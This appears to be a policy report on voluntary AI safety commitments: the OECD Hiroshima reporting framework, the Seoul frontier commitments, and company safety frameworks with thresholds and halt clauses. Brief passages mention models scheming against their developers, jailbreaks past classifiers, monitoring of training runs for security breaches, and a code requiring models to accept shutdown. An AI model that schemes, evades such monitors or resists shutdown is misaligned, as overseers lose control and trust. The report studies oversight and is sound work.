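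For the Brookings study, published in January 2026, Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed civil society groups, staff at major developers and deployers, and people who had helped design the framework. They wanted to hear from both organisations that had reported and those that had not.

The main finding is that the framework's flexibility brought in a wide range of organisations but made the results hard to compare. Thirteen reports described practices across a whole company, one focused on specific models and ten mixed the two. Eight were written from the point of view of a developer and six from that of a deployer, an organisation that uses AI systems. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages.

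Even the fuller answers were mostly general. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. They also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less specific information than others and relied on documents they had already published, even though they had the staff to answer in detail.

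The survey is the weakest part of the study. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and the largest group of respondents was other researchers. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness is presumably lower among companies that use AI in general, because people who answer a survey on AI governance are likely to follow the subject. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and that one of the researchers has since joined Amazon Web Services. All 24 reports are public, so the findings about them are easy to check.

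### Why companies took part, and why some objected to ranking

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi approached all 19 of the first participants and interviewed 11, seven of them Japanese and four American. They held the interviews online in April and May 2025, spending 30 to 45 minutes with each company. In most cases they spoke to the people who had drafted the reports, who answered in a personal capacity on condition of anonymity. The other eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not give interviews. The results therefore reflect large companies that were willing to report and to be interviewed.

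These companies wrote their reports for different readers. Some wanted to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms, and others hoped to influence regulators at home. Companies that sell to businesses wrote for clients deciding which supplier to trust, while some wrote mainly for the public. Many also valued preparing the report because it made departments discuss who was responsible for what. This is the best evidence in any of the studies that reporting might change what companies do, although it rests on the companies' own accounts.

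Many interviewees found the questions unclear about how much detail to give and whether to answer for a particular model or the whole company. Some liked the vagueness, because a loose definition of advanced AI let the framework cover newer developments such as AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence.

The sharpest disagreement came at a meeting at the University of Tokyo on 3 June 2025, attended by most of the interviewees as well as officials and academics. Some attendees objected strongly when Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking. The researchers concluded that crude scores could discourage companies from reporting, and that external audits might work better outside the framework. Slides from the Ema Lab, The University of Tokyo (2025), add that auditors, rating agencies and the media should not rank or score participants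 without considering how their business models differ.

This is a fair objection to a single league table. Comparing scores for a nine-page report from an advisory firm and a report from OpenAI would mean little, and a voluntary scheme risks losing participants if it punishes them for reporting. But the OECD launched the framework partly to make companies' risk measures comparable, and the objection is much less convincing for a handful of frontier developers answering the same question about model weights. Comparison can also encourage participation. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a company with better practices than its rivals gains little reputation from reporting if readers cannot see the difference. Researchers scored the White House signatories without needing the companies' permission, and others could do the same with these reports.

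### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a second version of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version should make reporting easier, especially for small and medium-sized companies. It keeps the seven sections but combines tick-boxes with written answers.

Organisations now first identify themselves as model developers, application developers, deployers or a combination, and each question comes with a recommendation on who should answer it. The question on sources of training data, for example, is mainly for model developers. These changes address one of the most common complaints about the first version.

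The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also changed the question that Anthropic and OpenAI answered so differently. An organisation first ticks the methods it uses to classify risks, one of which is setting capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. It then answers a written question about how it defines the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless reduced. The question cites the Seoul commitments of 2024 as one source of such thresholds. An organisation without formal thresholds can describe how it makes decisions instead.

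New questions also cover AI agents. An organisation that builds or uses them can tick the controls it applies, such as limits on which tools an agent may use or a way for people to interrupt it. It can also tick "Not currently implemented", which lets it disclose a gap without a written explanation. Another new question is whether national AI safety institutes take part in an organisation's testing.

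The boxes should make it far easier to count how many developers claim to follow a given practice. They also leave a fixed record, unlike a link to a company's own website. But a tick does not show how well a company follows a practice, and a list of approved practices makes it easy to choose the right answers. The OECD still does not verify the reports. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that organisations disclose which parts of a report an outside auditor had checked, who checked them and what they found. Such disclosure would probably do more for the reports' credibility than any change of format.

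### Who pledged, and who reported

At the launch, the OECD published a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under the new version. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications puts the number at 57 in its guide for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The list included Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and SoftBank. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on it, although Meta was one of 17 organisations that helped to develop the original framework.

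The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to submit reports by 1 September 2026. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more by 19 November. Of the 35, ten came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. France had produced none in the first cycle, but it held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, which probably explains much of the increase. As in the first cycle, no organisation listed under Italy or the United Kingdom reported.

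About 20 of the 57 organisations that pledged had published a report by 19 November. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere had done so, but Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank had not. The OECD accepts reports at any time and the September date applied only to its analysis, so the missing reports do not necessarily break the pledge. Amazon was also late in the first cycle. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists it among the companies that had pledged to take part, but Amazon's report appeared on 31 October 2025, more than six months after the deadline.

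Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported again even though they were not on the list of companies that had pledged. Google appears to have reported again too, which would mean that 16 of the 25 first-cycle participants came back. Meta and xAI have not reported in either cycle, and neither has any Chinese developer.

The four reports published in November came from By My Side Labs in South Korea, SUHUL in the United States, Cognisant in Japan and Odysai in France. None is a leading AI developer, and none was on the list of pledges. These late reports widened participation slightly but added none of the missing large companies.

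Companies have little to lose by staying out, since the framework carries no penalty for failing to report or to follow through on a pledge. Bogen and colleagues suggest governments and large buyers of AI could consider good reports when awarding contracts. One interviewee in the Tokyo study thought investors could have a similar effect if they came to value the reports, but several others said the framework was still poorly understood even inside their own companies.

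## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul in 2024

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish a safety framework explaining when a model would be too dangerous to build or release. They had to do so before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Neither the White House nor the G7 had set such a deadline. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they hosted together. Sixteen companies agreed to it at the time and four more joined later.

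Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed frameworks when they signed, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the pledge as drawing on them. The pledge also condenses all eight White House promises of 2023 into one sentence of "current best practices" that the signatories affirm. The part after that sentence is new.

### Three outcomes and eight commitments

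The full text, in AGORA's copy, has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Five of the eight belong to the first outcome, which is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. The first four work as a procedure:

1. The company assesses a model's risks across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
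2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitors how close its models are to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
3. It explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by securing unreleased weights.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It goes on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

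Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and tests suggest that its new model can do this. The company adds filters that block such requests, tightens security around the weights and tests again. It may release the model only if testers cannot get past the filters. If the company could not protect the weights from theft, it would have to stop developing the model, since a stolen copy would have no filters.

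The fifth commitment is to keep investing in the ability to carry out the first four. The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment, which is to assign roles and resources for carrying out the first five. For the third outcome, transparency, companies promise to publish how they are implementing the commitments and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play.

Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details with trusted actors, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered. Anthropic would therefore share them with the US government and Zhipu AI with the Chinese government, although the British and South Korean governments announced the pledge.

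### What each company decides for itself

Each company decides where to set its thresholds, which is the most important choice under the commitments. The text contains no common threshold, no list of dangers that a framework must cover and no required test. Companies can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use it. A note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore make opposite decisions about release while both keeping the commitments.

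Governments knew about this gap. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries at the summit aimed to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society in time for the Paris summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies had agreed to work with governments on defining the thresholds. The text of the commitments is looser, since thresholds only "should" take in advice from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the eight commitments.

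Companies did not quickly adopt common thresholds after Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that all twelve frameworks then public scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

The company also makes the final decision itself, because it may proceed if it "assess[es]" that the remaining risk is low enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls the halt clause "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. That seems too generous, because a company under pressure can proceed without breaking the clause by setting a higher threshold or deciding that its safeguards are good enough.

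The halt clause, however, makes no exception for what competitors do. This has become important. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their rivals do.

It is arguable whether these changes breach the Seoul pledge. The text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause promise in February 2026. But this provision concerns how companies meet the three outcomes, and it is hard to read it as permission to abandon the halt clause. The pledge does not appoint anyone to decide whether a company has breached it.

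Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report prepared for the summit, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

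*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the pledge as close to the best available short of every company adopting one specific policy. But it regretted that the text didn't address scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, or companies' in-house use of models. The complaint about in-house use is only partly right, because the halt clause covers development as well as deployment and so can apply to a model that is never released. However, the text includes no specific check before a company's own staff start using a new model.

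### The signatories

The first sixteen companies came from six countries. The British government added more organisations to its page for the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

| Country | First signatories, May 2024 | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
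| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was at first the only Chinese company to sign the commitments, and the reasons for this are poorly documented. China's government did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which state leaders adopted the same day, and this might have deterred other Chinese firms.

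The Chinese companies that did not sign the Seoul pledge probably did not object to its content. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes as similar in language to the Seoul text. Some firms may have preferred a Chinese forum, or the summit's hosts may not have approached them.

Zhipu also seems more willing than its Chinese competitors to join foreign safety initiatives. According to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019. A Tsinghua professor, Ya-Qin Zhang, publicly welcomed the Seoul commitments. Of the three Chinese companies in the 2026 index, only Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence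 until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it. The survey and the statement came after Seoul, so they are only indirect evidence of why Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments.

### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In March 2025, just after the deadline, METR's online list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. METR's December 2025 list names the same twelve.

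| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Had only a draft in March 2025, and a full version by December | xAI |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Had published none by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

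The deadline seems to have had an effect. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025. Since METR had already counted twelve companies with frameworks by March, most of the 2025 frameworks must have appeared within about three months, around the time of the Paris summit. Of the seventeen signatories that had no framework before Seoul, nine had produced at least a draft by March. After the summit, the remaining companies had little reason to hurry, and none published a framework in the rest of the year.

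American companies were much more likely to keep the promise to publish a framework. Nine of the eleven US signatories did so, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). The follow-through was far less international than the agreement itself, which Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had called a world first because so many leading AI companies from different parts of the globe had agreed to the same commitments.

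In a June 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues also count eight of the twenty companies as having no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. They rely on METR's list, so their count is not a separate check. Using more recent evidence, collected until 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that two of the eight, Zhipu and Mistral, still had not published a framework. Its index does not assess the other six, so eight remains the latest full count.

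Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers of the models with the greatest risks give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have a framework that the public cannot see, which would not meet its Seoul commitment to publish one.

### Whether publication is a fair test

The promise to publish was easy to check because it had a deadline and anyone could look online. Promises that companies carry out in private are harder to track. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly, and outsiders learned of this only through the press.

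The test also applies to every signatory, because they all promised to publish a framework, whatever models they have. A company such as Samsung might argue that it has no frontier model and that most of the other commitments therefore require nothing of it for now.

We learn much less from a company passing the test than from one failing it. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later spotted Anthropic's deletions from its website, graded the original sixteen signatories soon after the deadline and concluded that ten had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, breaks down the same results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that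 partly met them and six that fell short.

These figures are consistent with METR's list, which shows that ten of the original sixteen companies had at least a draft in March 2025. The two groups measured different things, and the four companies that fall between their counts probably explain most of the difference. The Midas Project judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even for the companies that did best.

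Deciding which documents count as frameworks also takes judgement. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR lists both separately because the pledge was for a framework focused on severe risks. Cohere's document did count, but Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, gave it 8 percent, the lowest score of the twelve.

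One study scored each company's safety framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Companies could improve substantially by adopting each other's best practices, since a framework that matched the highest score on every criterion would reach 54 percent.

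The Seoul pledge demands far less than those criteria do, so a company can score low without breaking it. But one finding that bears directly on the pledge is that most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision. The fourth Seoul commitment requires "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold. A company that says only that it may consider pausing has hardly set out an explicit process, even if it published its framework on time.

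The Effective Altruism Forum post predicted part of this problem in May 2024. It argued that people mostly discussed which companies had safety plans and paid little attention to their contents, so a company could publish a basically meaningless framework without anyone noticing. The scoring exercises suggest that this prediction was too pessimistic, since outsiders did read the frameworks and found many of the weak points. They could do this only because the companies had published the frameworks, which is a good reason to keep publication as the first test.

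A fairer second test would use the pledge's own requirements: whether an outsider could tell that a model had crossed the threshold, what the company would then do, and how it chose the threshold. It is harder to establish whether the company follows its framework. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, but for Anthropic it cites the company's own answer to the institute's survey.

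## The safety frameworks companies write for themselves

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. These consist mostly of if-then rules that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Each company writes its own rules and can revise them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most developed frameworks. Anthropic's was at version 3.4 by July 2026, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April 2026. All three cover the risk that a model helps someone with biological weapons, so that risk is convenient for comparing them.

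### One risk under three policies

Each company has a lower and a higher threshold for biological weapons, which it groups with chemical weapons or a wider set of weapons.

| Company | Lower threshold | Response | Higher threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon | Keep its current "ASL-3" protections or better | Model can replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon | Extend the same protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
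| OpenAI | "High": model helps novices create known threats | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release | "Critical": model helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work itself | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Model helps groups with low to medium resources cause "significant" harm | Safeguards in proportion to the harm | Model helps the same groups cause "severe" harm | Tighter security; a written safety case for release |

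Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of measures that includes classifiers (smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and controls against theft of the model weights.

OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If the company instead compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every generation would make the next one look less dangerous. Anthropic similarly uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its higher threshold.

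Other parts of the thresholds are vague. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean helping 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Google DeepMind's two levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research group GovAI, says the company doesn't explain how they differ in practice.

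### How the companies test

OpenAI tests a model's knowledge of five stages in making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. It also tests whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order materials online. The company runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. Each automated test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, then reviews the results and can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work by an outside group.

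Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which models are meant to reach before they become dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close it is to the dangerous level, with help from internal and external experts as needed. If the company decides that the model is still far from that level, it may move the alert threshold. That makes sense if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets a company facing a delay decide that the threshold was too low.

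In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough from the threshold, because it thought tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. It now says it can't specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

This flexibility makes lapses harder to identify. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but it could identify them only because the old rules were specific enough to make a breach clear. Under the current policy, whether an evaluation is too weak is more likely to be a matter of opinion.

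### Safeguards and final decisions

The policies differ most at the higher threshold. OpenAI promises to stop until it knows what adequate safeguards would look like. Anthropic promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones, although it recommends that the industry go much further, to roughly level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's policy has separate columns for what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

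Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for misuse risks. According to the GovAI review, this is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access. Google DeepMind's safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, so a model that could help with a biological weapon can stay in development and in-house use without them, provided the company considers the model's weights secure enough.

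At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee decides, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, and the board can reverse decisions. According to the GovAI review, Google DeepMind doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

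No outsider has a veto under these arrangements, but Anthropic goes furthest in letting outsiders comment. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must obtain an external review if a report covers what the company calls a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their findings. It also promises to have outsiders check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

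Some companies now have a second framework for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to cover its duties under Californian and EU rules. This framework includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's voluntary framework is better known but doesn't track manipulation as a severe risk, so anyone who reads only that one will miss part of what the company has committed to managing.

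### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

OpenAI says its criteria for choosing which risks to track draw partly on Meta's framework. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with adding detail on how it identifies risks and with including provisions on loss of control. The institute still wants measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows the framework.

xAI has a more basic problem. The institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes its thresholds effectively non-binding. It also found no data on whether xAI's models could speed up AI research, a risk that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track.

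Microsoft also has a safety framework, which covers how the company manages risk. In September 2026 it drafted the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which governs how its models behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code requires a model to put human control above its own capability and autonomy and above finishing a task. The model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

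A model could obey this code perfectly while Microsoft released it too early or protected its weights poorly, so the code can't replace a safety framework. The code may be easier to check than a framework, because outsiders with access to a model can test whether it tries to get around a restriction but can't observe a meeting about whether to release it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

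### How the halt clauses changed

Among the four companies that the institute's reviewers criticised for weakening their pause pledges, the change is clearest at Anthropic.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, version 2.2: "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | February 2026, version 3.0: separate company plans and industry-wide recommendations. In July's version 3.4: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
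| OpenAI | December 2023, first version: four risk levels, with Critical at the top | April 2025, version 2: two levels. At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; new rules for when a rival has weaker ones |

The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* interprets a Critical score under the first version as an instruction to stop training the model. OpenAI therefore still has a halt clause, but in April 2025 it added a provision that lets it require weaker safeguards in response to a competitor's actions.

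Under Google DeepMind's current rules, a model that has crossed a threshold for misuse may proceed if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable and the weights adequately secure. Otherwise, the company would presumably have to hold the model back, but it decides what risk is acceptable and may consider rivals' models when it does.

Anthropic replaced its old promise partly with new reporting duties. It publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", but it will try not to make one easier simply because it failed to meet it. Outsiders have more to read and criticise than they did under the old policy, but the reporting duties do not oblige the company to stop.

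A company can also weaken a promise by narrowing the promised safeguard. In May 2025, the month its ASL-3 protections first took effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological risk came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing suggests that a company can easily adjust a requirement just as it begins to apply.

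Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new version, cites the old policy's escape clause, which covered the case where other developers didn't keep to similar commitments. A commenter on the post replied that the policy had read as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. The escape clause made the revision legitimate under the policy's own terms, but a promise that a company may withdraw when keeping it would hurt the company gives the public little assurance beforehand.

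### A halt clause put to the test

OpenAI was the first of these companies to say that one of its models might have reached a threshold with an explicit halt clause. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed down, citing both Astra and a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

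The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra remained paused until they could move to more secure systems, but some training and evaluation that met the new requirements went ahead.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involved tool use by models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and should pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

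It is hard to determine whether this satisfied the halt clause. The clause required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If its new security rules were that standard, OpenAI could resume work as soon as it had set them. The clause doesn't require anyone else to agree that the standard is high enough.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it apparently didn't. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's August announcement that a rewrite was in progress. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for the safety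 documentation that the company thought every frontier reinforcement learning run should have, and said that a framework for these practices was still being developed.

The episode is still better evidence for halt clauses than anything before it. OpenAI delayed valuable work at what it called great cost, without waiting for its competitors. But the security incident would have been a reason to slow down even without a framework, so it is unclear how much of the delay the clause caused.

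### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three companies now take account of what their competitors do, but in different ways.

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

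Google DeepMind's version is looser. When the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it can consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable models have similar security.

Promising to match a rival's standards could have very different effects from promising to stay ahead of them, even though the wording differs little. If two companies promise only to match each other, each cut by one permits a cut by the other. They could not both keep lowering their standards if each had promised to remain more protective than the other. Google DeepMind also requires a judgement that its own security is adequate, which should limit the decline, but it gives the other company's level of security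 as one example of what can make its own adequate.

Under its own framework, if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but wants to continue partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish its reasoning about competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument that its contribution is small plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

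Anthropic also promises to delay its work in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold back as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will hold back until its own are at least as good.

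Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have similar models and at least one has poor safeguards. Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of such automation. A model could therefore reach the higher threshold for biological weapons without either promise to delay applying, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

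The company revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to define. After the July revision, a constant pace of progress doesn't count as crossing it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition matters because the threshold also determines when the promises to delay apply and when an external review can become compulsory.

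### Would a lone pause reduce the risk?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Google DeepMind argues similarly that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

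The argument is strongest for misuse when several models have similar abilities. Suppose one company blocks 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons and another, with an equally capable model, blocks 90 percent. An attacker already has good reason to prefer the second model. If the first company withdraws, the attacker loses nothing, and ordinary customers move to the less careful company.

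If only one company has a dangerous capability, withholding the model would keep that capability from attackers until another company caught up, which might give governments time to prepare. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its promise to delay when it has a clear lead. It doesn't explain why the promise should cover automated AI research but not biological weapons.

The argument is also weaker for accidents and for models that act against their developers' intentions, because in these cases each company's systems are a separate source of danger. If two companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75 percent. If one company stops, the total falls to 5 percent, and the other company's risk would have to almost double to cancel that reduction. The real probabilities are unknown, but the example shows that Anthropic's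 conclusion requires competitors to respond by taking much greater risks. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was partly a response to dangers of this kind inside its own research systems, which a rival's restraint would not have reduced.

The length of a pause matters too. A company that stops for a few weeks can keep studying its existing models and will probably keep its customers, but one that stops for two years may lose its researchers, income and influence. Anthropic's argument is persuasive against a company making an open-ended promise to pause even if its competitors don't. It doesn't rule out promising a short, fixed delay, though Anthropic's policy includes no such promise.

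Williams and Freund think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But they worry that other companies will use the change to Anthropic's commitments as an excuse to weaken their own promises without doing enough to compensate.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, within a few days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers depend on many companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. The companies haven't defined what would trigger or end a pause, and none has promised to pause first.

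### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest recent attempt to grade companies on their safety work, including these frameworks. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six categories, with evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute relied mainly on public documents but also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in each category, deciding for themselves how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

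| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
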